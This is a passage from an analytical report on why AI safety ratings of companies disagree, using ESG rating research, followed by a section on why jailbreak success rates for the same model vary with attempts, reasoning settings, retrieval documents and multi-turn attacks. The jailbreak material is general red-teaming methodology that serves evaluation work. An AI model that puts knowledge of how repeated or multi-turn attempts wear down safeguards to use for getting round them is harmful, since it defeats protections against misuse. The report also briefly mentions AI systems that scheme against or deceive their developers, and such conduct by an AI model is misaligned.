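Anthropic's lead also depends on the weights within some of the four ratings. In Stelling and colleagues' breakdown, OpenAI beats Anthropic on two of SaferAI's four dimensions, by 32% to 26% on risk identification and by 28% to 21% on risk analysis and evaluation. Anthropic comes first overall because it leads on risk treatment (41% to 38%) and especially governance (49% to 35%). If governance counted for 15% of the total instead of SaferAI's 25%, and the difference were shared equally among the other three dimensions, OpenAI would be slightly ahead.

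AI Lab Watch rates Google DeepMind above Anthropic in three of its seven categories: planning (26% to 14%), preparing for AI systems that might scheme against their developers (8% to 3%), and preparing for extreme security threats (5% to 3%). No company scores well on the last two. Anthropic leads overall largely because of its scores in risk assessment and safety research, which together carry 41% of the weight.

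Anthropic's position is strongest in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, where it had the best score in all six domains and so would have ranked first under any weighting of them. By July 2026 it led in five, as OpenAI had overtaken it in risk assessment. The institute attributed this to OpenAI's broader set of tests and more varied outside testers.

First place among these five companies is also weak evidence of a high standard. In the Transparency Index, Anthropic is in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36 points out of 100. The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78.

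### How much of the agreement is built in?

Some of the agreement could come from evaluators using the same material. FLI borrows the most, and what it borrows has changed between editions.

| FLI edition | From SaferAI | From AI Lab Watch | Outside test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Its assessment of companies' safety frameworks | Its list of safety research | Two Stanford benchmarks, TrustLLM, a UK AI Security Institute challenge and Cisco's tests |
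| December 2025 | Its indicators | The list, with newer papers and more companies added | The Stanford benchmarks, TrustLLM and tests from the Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Its indicators and the evidence it had gathered | The list, with the same kinds of additions | The same sources as in December |

The biggest change is in the first column. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute wrote that its domain on safety frameworks "imports" SaferAI's assessment. In December, it used SaferAI's indicators, but its own reviewers did all the scoring. The change is easy to miss because the December report still has a sentence from July crediting SaferAI with the analysis.

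The four indicators in FLI's safety frameworks domain have almost the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions. If shared criteria produce agreement, the two evaluators should agree most in this domain, and they do. Of the five companies, Anthropic had FLI's highest safety frameworks score in December 2025 (2.65), followed by OpenAI (2.55), Google DeepMind (2.45), Meta (1.62) and xAI (1.50). These scores have a rank correlation of 0.90 with SaferAI's total scores, compared with 0.70 for FLI's overall scores.

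FLI's reviewers and SaferAI's scorers ranked Google DeepMind and Meta in opposite orders on safety frameworks, even though both groups judged written frameworks under the same four headings. FLI's reviewers put Google DeepMind well ahead, by 0.83 on a scale up to 4.3, while SaferAI's scorers put Meta ahead by a point.

Google DeepMind's grade in this domain also rose from D+ in July 2025, when FLI imported SaferAI's assessment, to C+ in December, when FLI took only the indicators. Meta and xAI stayed at D+. Google DeepMind's grade may have risen because FLI's reviewers were no longer relying on SaferAI's assessment, or because the company had expanded its framework to cover harmful manipulation and misalignment, which a reviewer praised. We can't tell from the grades alone which explanation is right.

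Leaving out the safety frameworks domain, where the borrowing occurs, doesn't change the order of FLI's overall ranking, so the rank correlation with SaferAI is still 0.70. The average of the other five domains in December 2025 would be 2.67 for Anthropic, 2.26 for OpenAI, 2.01 for Google DeepMind, 1.10 for xAI and 1.00 for Meta. Shared criteria therefore explain little of the agreement between the two overall rankings, although they explain some of the agreement about frameworks.

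AI Lab Watch's contribution is probably smaller. Its list informs only one indicator, which at equal weights makes up about 4% of FLI's overall score. Neither AI Lab Watch nor the Stanford team relied on FLI's grades, yet their two company rankings match perfectly.

FLI's grade for current harms draws on outside test results, including Stanford's safety benchmarks. SaferAI doesn't use these results, so they give the two evaluators no extra reason to agree. But if a reader treats a company's poor result on one of those benchmarks and its poor grade for current harms as separate evidence, they may be counting the same test twice.

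### Comparing each rating with its own earlier editions

Disagreement between evaluators is easier to interpret when compared with how much each evaluator's own scores change between editions. If one evaluator's ranking shifts a good deal from one edition to the next, a correlation of 0.70 with another evaluator's ranking looks less worrying. This comparison is difficult because both the companies and the rating methods change between editions.

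The Transparency Index shows the largest reversal. Fortune (2023) reported that in the first edition Meta scored 54, OpenAI 48, Google 40 and Anthropic 36. The 2025 edition ranks these four companies in the opposite order, a rank correlation of −1. Between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29, so Anthropic rose in the order partly because it lost the fewest points.

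The index's average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025 (Wan and colleagues give 40 in their summary, and Stanford CRFM rounds it to 41). Changes in how open companies were don't fully explain either shift. The questions stayed the same in 2024, but the team began asking companies for reports, and companies used them to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, the questions were stricter, and 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

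The mix of companies also changed. In 2025, Stanford scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without them, the average would have been about 49 instead of 41. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The fall in the average is good evidence that companies did worse on Stanford's test, but it overstates how much less they told the public.

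SaferAI's first rating, in 2024, is of little use for measuring change because it used a 0-to-5 scale and drew on wider evidence than the current rating does. Multiplying an old score by 20 would convert it to the current scale, but the two scores would still be based on different evidence. Stelling and colleagues say they now keep the method fixed so that readers can follow companies over time.

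SaferAI's scores have changed within a few months, even with similar criteria. Meta's lead over Google DeepMind on risk identification shrank from 16 points in July 2025 to one point in the retitled paper. When companies updated their frameworks, the scorers rescored the affected criteria and then checked the other companies' scores for consistency, so both the updated frameworks and changes in the scorers' judgment could have contributed.

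AI Lab Watch offers no continuous series either, because Stein-Perlman redid its content from scratch in 2025.

That leaves FLI, which has kept its six domains and its grading scale through the last three editions.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
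| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |

FLI's top three companies have kept their places in every edition, and Anthropic's score has barely changed. The order below them is much less stable. The rank correlation between the last two editions is 0.79 for the eight companies in both. FLI's order therefore changed between those editions about as much as it differs from other evaluators' orders, although these comparisons cover different numbers of companies.

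Some of this movement reflects what companies did. In 2026, xAI failed to return FLI's survey for the first time since the index began, and its score fell by 0.52. Meta returned the survey in 2026 but not in 2025, and its score rose by 0.22. Returning the survey affects scores, but it may not be the main reason for either change. The two companies also swapped places, which brings FLI's ranking closer to those of the other evaluators. With FLI's July 2026 order, its correlation with each of the other three 2025 ratings would be 0.90.

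DeepSeek's scores are a less believable record of its conduct. They rose by 0.65 between July and December 2025, then fell by 0.55. In December, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) began giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to correct a bias towards Western practice that it had acknowledged in July. It also added two reviewers and dropped the Cisco and UK robustness tests. In July, FLI had urged DeepSeek to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" that let users easily get around its model's safeguards. Z.ai, the other Chinese company in both editions, gained 0.50, while no Western company gained more than 0.32. The changes in method probably account for part of the rise, but they can't explain the later fall, since FLI kept the regulatory summary in 2026.

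Less visible changes, such as moving an indicator to another domain, can also affect scores. In July 2025, lobbying on AI safety laws was one of five indicators under governance. By December, FLI had moved a similar indicator on policy engagement to information sharing, where it was one of ten. The domains count equally, so if a reviewer also weighted the indicators within each domain equally, the move would have halved this indicator's weight, from about 3.3% of the overall score to 1.7%.

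The letter grades add another source of instability, because a company has to reach a letter's full numerical value to earn it. In July 2026, three of the nine companies were within 0.02 of a grade boundary. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, Meta earned a D+ by 0.02, and Google DeepMind earned a C by 0.01.

Very little disagreement among reviewers is enough to change a company's overall letter grade. Suppose all seven reviewers grade a domain, and one of them lowers a company's grade by one step, which is usually worth 0.3. The domain score falls by 0.3 ÷ 7, and the overall score by a sixth of that, or about 0.007. Two or three such changes would have lowered Google DeepMind to a C-, and about three increases of the same size would have raised OpenAI to a C+. Each reviewer's grade counts for more in domains that fewer reviewers grade.

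The Future of Life Institute also prints arrows to show which companies have moved since the last edition, based on their letter grades rather than their numerical scores. OpenAI has a downward arrow although its score fell by only 0.03, while Alibaba Cloud's fell by 0.11 and it has no arrow.

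## Why do the company ratings disagree?

Two evaluators can disagree about a company because they count different things, score the same thing differently, or weight it differently. Finance researchers have estimated how much each of these causes contributes to disagreement among ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct, which investors use to decide which shares to buy. Agencies have rated thousands of companies on ESG, which provides far more data than the ratings of a few AI developers.

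*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ESG ratings of 924 companies, mostly using data from 2014. The correlation between two agencies' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. A company in one agency's top tenth could be below average at another. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99. Creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability that a borrower will default, while each ESG agency has to decide for itself what good conduct is. AI safety evaluators are in much the same position.

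### Splitting a disagreement into parts

Berg and colleagues divide disagreement between rating agencies into scope, measurement and weight. Agencies diverge in scope when one counts something, such as lobbying, that another leaves out. They diverge in measurement when both count labour practices, for example, but one looks at staff turnover and the other at court cases. They diverge in weight when they give labour practices different shares of the total score.

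To separate the three, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, taxes and product safety. For each company, they averaged an agency's indicators within a category to get a category score. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each agency's published ratings from these scores. The weighted scores accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in the ratings, so the researchers could treat each rating as a weighted sum.

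A made-up example shows the last step. Suppose two evaluators score one AI developer as follows.

| Category | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Written policies | 60, weight 50% | 30, weight 70% |
| Model tests | 40, weight 50% | Not covered |
| Whistleblowing | Not covered | 10, weight 30% |
| Total | 50 | 24 |

The totals differ by 26 points. Scope, the difference in points from categories that only one evaluator covers, contributes 0.5 × 40 − 0.3 × 10 = 17 points. To isolate measurement, the researchers apply a common weight of 60% to the shared category, which gives 0.6 × (60 − 30) = 18 points. Weight contributes the remainder, 26 − 17 − 18 = −9 points. It is negative because Evaluator A scores the policies higher but gives them less weight, which brings the totals closer together.

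Berg and colleagues did this for every company and every pair of agencies, then calculated how much each part contributed to the variation in the differences. On average, measurement contributed 56%, scope 38% and weight 6%, but the shares varied a lot between pairs. For KLD and MSCI, two ratings from the same provider, scope contributed 81% and measurement only 17%, probably because both drew on similar data. For Moody's ESG and Refinitiv, which are similar in scope, measurement contributed 79%.

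When the researchers used a different decomposition method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weights still mattered little. The small role of weights is therefore their most robust result.

The agencies' measurements differ even on some matters of public record. Their scores for whether a company has separate people as chair and chief executive had an average correlation of only 0.59. The agencies may have found different documents, as Wan and colleagues' manual search and AI agent did.

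Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, where an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in the others. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores after they controlled for the company and category being scored. AI ratings could have the same problem. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) who admires a company's research may judge its whistleblowing policy more favorably. Anthropic leads in five of FLI's six domains, which could reflect a halo effect or a real lead in most areas. FLI could check by removing company names from some grading sheets, although reviewers would often recognize the company from the details.

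Nobody can yet calculate the same three shares for AI ratings, because four of the main ratings have only five companies in common and FLI doesn't publish marks for individual indicators. The ESG shares are also a poor guess for AI, because the AI evaluators differ more in what they set out to measure. All six ESG agencies set out to rate the same broad thing, while SaferAI rates only written policies and Stanford rates only transparency. Scope therefore probably explains more of the disagreement among AI ratings than the 38% it explains in ESG. It is still possible to look for the causes of a single disagreement.

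### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI puts Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch and FLI both put Google DeepMind well ahead.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the reversal to SaferAI's focus on explicit commitments in companies' frameworks. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling and more detailed ones on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other evaluators also count safety research and model cards. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the ratings complement rather than contradict each other.

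The scores support much of this explanation. Google DeepMind leads Meta by about 16 points on AI Lab Watch. Multiplying the difference in each category by its weight shows that risk assessment, which is mainly about testing models for dangerous capabilities, contributes 7.6 points of that lead, while published safety research and help for outside researchers together contribute 3.9. These areas make up 70% of the lead, but SaferAI gives no credit for completed tests or published research. Similarly, in FLI's December 2025 scores, the safety frameworks domain contributes only 0.14 of Google DeepMind's 0.98 lead, and the other five domains contribute the rest.

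SaferAI rates Meta above Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch scores Google DeepMind higher than Meta in all seven of its categories, and the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a better grade in all six domains in July 2026, so no set of weights on those marks would put Meta ahead.

But scope can't fully explain the disagreement, because FLI's reviewers also disagree with SaferAI about the frameworks. In December 2025, they used the same four headings as SaferAI and scored Google DeepMind 0.83 above Meta and only 0.20 below Anthropic, while SaferAI's marks for the three companies look very different.

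| SaferAI dimension | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 22% | 23% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 21% | 27% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 27% | 20% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 12% | 15% |

SaferAI's one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind depends heavily on how it weights its dimensions. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter, and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, the two companies would have almost the same score, with Google DeepMind slightly higher. Some of FLI's reviewers may have weighted the frameworks similarly.

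Even so, no reweighting of SaferAI's marks can reproduce FLI's result. Google DeepMind leads Meta only on risk treatment, by 7 points, and it trails Anthropic there by 14. It doesn't lead Anthropic on anything, so under any weights its lead over Meta is at most half its gap to Anthropic. In FLI's grades, that lead is four times the gap. Uneven steps between letter grades might explain a little of this, but FLI's reviewers almost certainly judged the documents themselves differently from SaferAI. This is measurement divergence, and on this narrower question the two evaluators do contradict each other.

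Reasonable evaluators can disagree about which company's framework is better, depending on whether they put more value on detailed scenarios and firm promises or on breadth. SaferAI gave Meta 41% for risk modelling, the highest mark of the twelve companies. Meta describes concrete scenarios, such as an AI system that breaks into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without human help. Google DeepMind is the only company to cover all four of the risk areas that SaferAI suggests, including harmful manipulation, but it leaves itself more room than Meta does to change its commitments.

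FLI's grades have since moved closer to SaferAI's. By July 2026, Google DeepMind had fallen one step to a C on safety frameworks, and Meta had risen one step to a C-. FLI now credits Meta with giving more detail on how it identifies and models threats. It criticises Google DeepMind for retreating from its commitments to pause, and for not making clear who inside the company could halt a release without its executives' agreement. Both companies have revised their frameworks and one reviewer on the panel is new, so the shift doesn't show that FLI has adopted SaferAI's way of scoring.

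### How much do the weights matter?

AI Lab Watch publishes its category marks and weights, so anyone can recalculate the totals. The table shows the totals when all seven categories count equally, and when only risk assessment and the sharing of risk information count, each for half of the total.

| Company | Published weights | Equal weights | Risk assessment and information sharing only |
|---|---|---|---|
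| Anthropic | 27% (1st) | 25.6% (1st) | 39.5% (1st) |
| Google DeepMind | 21% (2nd) | 20.1% (2nd) | 21.0% (3rd) |
| OpenAI | 17% (3rd) | 15.4% (3rd) | 32.0% (2nd) |
| Meta | 5% (4th) | 4.4% (joint 4th) | 0.5% (5th) |
| xAI | 3% (5th) | 4.4% (joint 4th) | 14.5% (4th) |

Equal weights are a substantial change, since the published weights run from 6% for planning to 27% for risk assessment. Yet the top three companies stay in the same order, and their totals move by less than two points. Meta and xAI tie under equal weights because they have the same marks in five categories and swapped marks in the other two. Meta scored 28% for safety research (which Stein-Perlman weighted at 14%) and zero for sharing information (which he weighted at 8%), while xAI scored zero for safety research and 28% for sharing information.

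The change is much bigger in the last column, where OpenAI overtakes Google DeepMind. OpenAI would come out ahead however the weight was split between the two remaining categories, because it has the higher mark in both. But giving the other five categories a weight of zero removes them from the rating, so this is in effect a change of scope. The comparison fits Berg and colleagues' finding that, in ESG ratings, the choice of what to count mattered far more than how much each item counted.

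Between these extremes, changing a single weight can affect the ranking if the change is large enough. If information sharing counted for about 23% instead of 8%, and the other weights shrank in proportion, OpenAI would draw level with Google DeepMind. If it counted for one sixth, as FLI's own domain on information sharing does, Google DeepMind would still lead OpenAI by about 1.5 points. Planning, where Google DeepMind scores well, would have to rise from 6% to about 39% for the company to catch Anthropic. Anthropic's first place is therefore less sensitive to the choice of weights than Google DeepMind's second place.

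These results don't show that OpenAI is safer than Google DeepMind or that Stein-Perlman chose the wrong weights. The last column is useful to readers who mainly want to know which companies test for dangerous capabilities and report what they find, but it leaves out the category on AI systems that scheme against their developers, so readers worried about that risk don't have good reason to use it. Changing the weights also leaves every mark as it was, so it wouldn't correct any error in Stein-Perlman's assessment of a company's testing.

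Agreeing on weights would remove little of the disagreement between evaluators, although Berg and colleagues call weights the easiest source of disagreement to fix. For AI ratings, common weights would help when two companies are nearly level, as Anthropic and OpenAI are in SaferAI's rating, but they would not reduce the much larger disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind.

### What does a company's silence mean?

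Evaluators also have to decide how to score an indicator when a company has disclosed nothing about it. This decision can change the company's overall score more than any single mark. Suppose a rating has ten equally weighted indicators, and a company averages 50% on six but discloses nothing about the other four. The company scores 30% if the evaluator counts those four as zero, and 50% if the evaluator leaves them out.

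SaferAI, Stanford, and Wang and colleagues generally give a company no credit for what they can't find evidence of. Berg and colleagues similarly set the score to zero in their analysis when an agency had no data on a company in some category, and they acknowledge that this assumes missing data indicate poor performance.

Evaluators sometimes treat a company's silence as missing data. For example, SaferAI leaves out companies without a framework, and FLI does not grade spending on the security of model weights.

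When a company hasn't published something, FLI also asks about it in a survey. A company with a good but unpublished whistleblowing policy can describe it there and gain credit. Whistleblowing can make up about an eighth of the overall score, so a company that ignores the survey can lose much more than the credit for taking part.

The five companies that answered the survey in 2026 took the top five places in FLI's index, and the four that didn't took the bottom four. But the July 2025 edition is evidence that answering the survey isn't what earns a good grade. Only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered for that edition, according to the Future of Life Institute, yet Anthropic came first and Google DeepMind third. The 2026 pattern may instead reflect that companies that take safety seriously are more willing to answer questions about it.

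Evaluators have a good reason to count undisclosed items as failures. If they ignored these items, a company could raise its score by hiding whatever it did badly. Stelling and colleagues add that they chose practices that companies ought to document publicly, because outsiders need the documents to hold companies to account.

However, the rule treats every reason for silence alike. A small developer may have nobody to write policies. A company may keep its security measures secret because a description would help thieves. Another may give the information to its regulator and see no need to publish it. All three get the same zero as a company that has done nothing. An evaluator could at least report how much of each low score comes from missing evidence and how much from evidence of bad practice. Readers would then know which companies might score higher if they disclosed more.

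### Chinese developers

FLI acknowledged in July 2025 that its method was "rather Western-centric" and might lower the scores of Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. The method rewards companies for regulating themselves and sharing information, which are both less common in Chinese corporate culture. FLI also warned that language barriers might have affected how it assessed non-English sources, and that several of its indicators had limited relevance to Chinese companies.

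In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute said that Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, together with voluntary national standards, gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators. A rating based only on voluntary policies would not reflect this advantage.

By July 2026, FLI was less accommodating. It said the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than any safety leadership of their own, and it told all three to publish safety frameworks. It called leaving the control of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance "complete passivity".

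FLI can hold both views consistently. A company deserves credit for a precaution even if it was required, since the public gets the same protection either way. But a law on content labels does not cover how a developer should keep control of a system more capable than its staff. If the rules don't address a danger, an evaluator can reasonably ask what the company is doing about it.

The grades give some support to the worry about missing documents. In July 2026, Z.ai, like Alibaba Cloud, got a higher grade for current harms (C-) than for safety frameworks (D-), while Meta's two grades were the other way round. A rating based mainly on documents would therefore make the Chinese companies look worse than one based on tests. The grades don't prove that these companies have good internal processes, since a model can do well on a benchmark without them.

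### Open-weight models

Mistral, the French developer that came last in FLI's July 2026 index, objects to the method for a different reason. In a statement reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it said that FLI's approach penalises open-source work. Mistral publishes the weights of its models, so other companies can download and modify them. It argued that business customers decide how to adapt and deploy its models and can add the safety controls their situation requires. It also described openly available models as a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

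Mistral's criticism of some indicators has merit. One indicator measures whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training on new data). A company can refuse or monitor fine-tuning if it keeps the model on its own servers, but it has far less control once it has released the weights. Benchmarks also test models without the controls that a careful customer might add.

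These indicators are too few to explain Mistral's position, however. If reviewers weighted indicators equally, the fine-tuning indicator would account for under 2% of the overall score. Raising Mistral from zero to full marks on it would lift its total from 0.33 to 0.41, still below DeepSeek's 0.47. Full marks on the four sets of benchmarks as well would bring Mistral to at most 0.73, or seventh of nine.

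Most of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) criticisms of Mistral also have little to do with open weights. FLI faults the company for not publishing a safety framework, for weak results on safety benchmarks and for leaders who play down the risks of advanced AI. Mistral could publish a framework, answer FLI's survey and describe its whistleblowing policy and still release its models' weights. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai also release open-weight models, and all three scored higher than Mistral. FLI even gives companies some credit for openness, since one indicator covers support for outside safety researchers, including access to models.

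There is also a case for asking more of open-weight developers before a release. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Safeguards that customers add don't help if the person who downloads the model wants to misuse it.

Mistral's argument about concentrated power is harder for FLI to answer, because FLI lists the concentration of power among the real-world harms that its benchmarks fail to capture. An evaluator who counted this harm might rate open-weight developers higher. Better evidence on model safety could not settle that disagreement, because it would be about which harms the ratings should cover.

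### Does more disclosure bring agreement?

*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that ESG rating agencies disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. We might expect the opposite if missing evidence causes much of the disagreement between evaluators.

Companies that disclose a lot might also be larger and more complicated, and so harder to rate. To rule out explanations like this, the researchers compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between companies. They also looked at laws that forced some companies to disclose more, and compared the change in disagreement about those companies with the change for companies that the laws didn't affect. The result held in both tests, which is good evidence that disclosure caused more disagreement.

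One likely reason is that raters fall back on similar assumptions when a company discloses little, whereas a long report requires each of them to decide what matters and whether the results are good. A later paper, *ESG Reporting Divergence*, also interprets the finding as a sign that raters use more subjective judgement when companies disclose more.

Google DeepMind's ratings fit this explanation. The company publishes safety research and test results as well as a framework, and evaluators differ over whether to count the research and results. If it had published only the framework, AI Lab Watch would have had much less reason to rate it so far above Meta.

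A rough check across the five companies does not show clearly whether disclosure affects how much the ratings disagree. The check uses the Transparency Index to measure disclosure and compares it with how much each company's rank varies across the other three 2025 ratings. Anthropic disclosed the most and ranked first in all three, so more disclosure did not bring disagreement there. Google DeepMind disclosed the second most and ranked second, third and fourth. xAI disclosed the least and ranked fourth or fifth each time. Five companies are too few for a pattern to mean much, and those at the top and bottom of a ranking have less room to move than those in the middle.

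New laws may soon allow a better test of whether disclosure affects how much evaluators disagree. FLI reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A researcher could compare how much evaluators disagreed about each company before and after it published more, using developers not covered by those laws as a comparison group. The evaluators would have to keep their methods fixed in the meantime, which few have done so far.

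Ratings can become more informative even as they disagree more. If a company publishes nothing about its safety practices, two evaluators may both give it zero without knowing how it manages risk. If it then publishes its test results, the evaluators may disagree about whether the tests were hard enough, but readers will learn more about the company than they did from the matching zeros.

Christensen and colleagues also found that ESG agencies disagreed more about outcomes than about policies. An agency can more easily check whether a company has an emissions policy than decide whether its emissions are acceptable. If the same is true of AI safety ratings, evaluators will disagree more about how models behave than about what companies have promised.

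## Why do evaluators report different safety-test scores for the same model?

A safety-test score for one model depends on at least as many choices as a company rating does, although it looks harder to dispute. The evaluator sends the model a set of requests, counts the unsafe responses and reports a percentage. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies on evaluating language models and found no broad safety protocol that evaluators apply consistently to the leading models. Evaluators differ in the kind of attacker they assume, the number of attempts they allow, the judges they use and the way they report results.

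### Which harms are in the test?

One laboratory can reach nearly opposite conclusions about the same model when it tests for different harms. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of 14 language models. Kimi K2 Thinking was in the lowest of four tiers on everyday content risks, which range from harmful requests to false medical claims, but it ranked first on severe risks, such as deceiving or manipulating people.

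Some requests in a test may not be harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines 160 requests that an earlier study had used as examples of banned content. One of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about politics, only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were acceptable. The earlier study had reported that attacks in the politics category succeeded over 80% of the time on two OpenAI models. Many of those successes may have been appropriate answers to reasonable questions.

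A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, so Zhang and colleagues also sent harmless requests that contained sensitive words. Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash, a ByteDance model, accepted all the harmless requests but refused only 36% of the harmful ones. InternLM3 8B refused 81% of the harmful ones, but it also refused more harmless requests than other models did. An evaluator who counts only unsafe answers will rate InternLM3 above Doubao, but one who also counts needless refusals may not.

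### Which version, and with which settings?

People often use one name for a model that runs in several configurations. Cisco (2026) tested 15 commercial models, including xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on and off. Attacks that ran over several messages succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on, according to a summary on longform.social. Two evaluators of Grok 4.1 Fast could therefore report attack success rates that differ by a factor of about two because they used different reasoning settings.

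Giving a model documents to consult can affect its safety score even more. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) asked five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that didn't include the answer, and with documents on unrelated topics. All the documents came from Wikipedia.

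| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |

The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer to a harmful question. Qwen did better than Gemma without documents but worse when the documents contained the answer, so a company that plans to connect a model to its own files can't rely on a test of the model alone.

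The refusals in the last column overstate how cautious the models were, because in many of them the models said that the documents didn't contain the information. An evaluator who counts every refusal as safe behaviour would also be counting failures to find an answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because the questions would have violated the companies' terms of service, so larger models may respond differently.

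### How many attempts does the attacker get?

A model's responses vary, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report 2% and 87% for the same model if one allows a single attempt and the other allows 100.

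Two evaluators can report different scores for the same model because they count different things. An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed, but many studies report the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. The second figure can rise but not fall as the evaluator makes more attempts at each request.

When evaluators repeat each request, the share of requests that a model gives in to at least once can rise. How fast it rises depends on how the successful attempts are spread across requests. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of giving in to each of 100 requests on every attempt, while another always gives in to two of them and never to the rest. Both models give in to about 2% of requests on the first attempt, but only the first model's share rises with more attempts.

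| Attempts per request | 2% chance on every request | Always gives in to 2 requests in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% |

A test with one attempt per request can't tell these models apart, although a persistent attacker would find the first much easier to misuse.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2, an older Meta model. They varied its temperature, a setting that controls how random its responses are. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

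Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the 160 requests from the earlier study, undisguised, to a small version of Llama 2. The earlier study had reported that 31% succeeded with one response each. When Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 responses to each request at a very high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the earlier study's 17 attack methods had reached 88%, so repeating the undisguised requests came close to matching it, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used slightly different judges.

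*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) showed that changes of this kind can also reverse a ranking. On one model, one attack method led another by 32 percentage points, but trailed it by 50 after the researchers limited both to five responses per request. The researchers also changed how the first method searched for a successful wording, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal.

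The right number of attempts depends on the purpose of the test. A single attempt is a reasonable guide to what a curious user will see. Someone with a script and a harmful aim can try thousands of times, so a developer worried about that person needs the result from a hundred attempts.

### How hard does the evaluator try?

Evaluators also differ in the quality of their elicitation, which is the effort and tools they use to bring out what a model can or will do. A model usually looks safer when the evaluator puts in little effort.

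Cisco measured part of this effect by running single-turn and multi-turn tests on the same 15 models. The attacker sends only one message in a single-turn test, but can react to the model's replies and try again within the conversation in a multi-turn test. Cisco reports success rates of 2.19% to 64.91% for single-turn attacks and 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

The ranking of the models changed too. The technology news site DIGIT reported that Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, while Anthropic's Claude models were among the strongest against single messages. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models. A company that runs a chatbot for long conversations would learn little from the single-turn ranking.

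An evaluator can also report how much effort it takes to get harmful help from a model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and ranked them by its estimate of how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. This cost is easier to interpret than a percentage that depends on an arbitrary number of attempts. But the estimate still depends on the testers' skill, since a better attacker might find a cheaper way.

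### Who decides that a response is unsafe?

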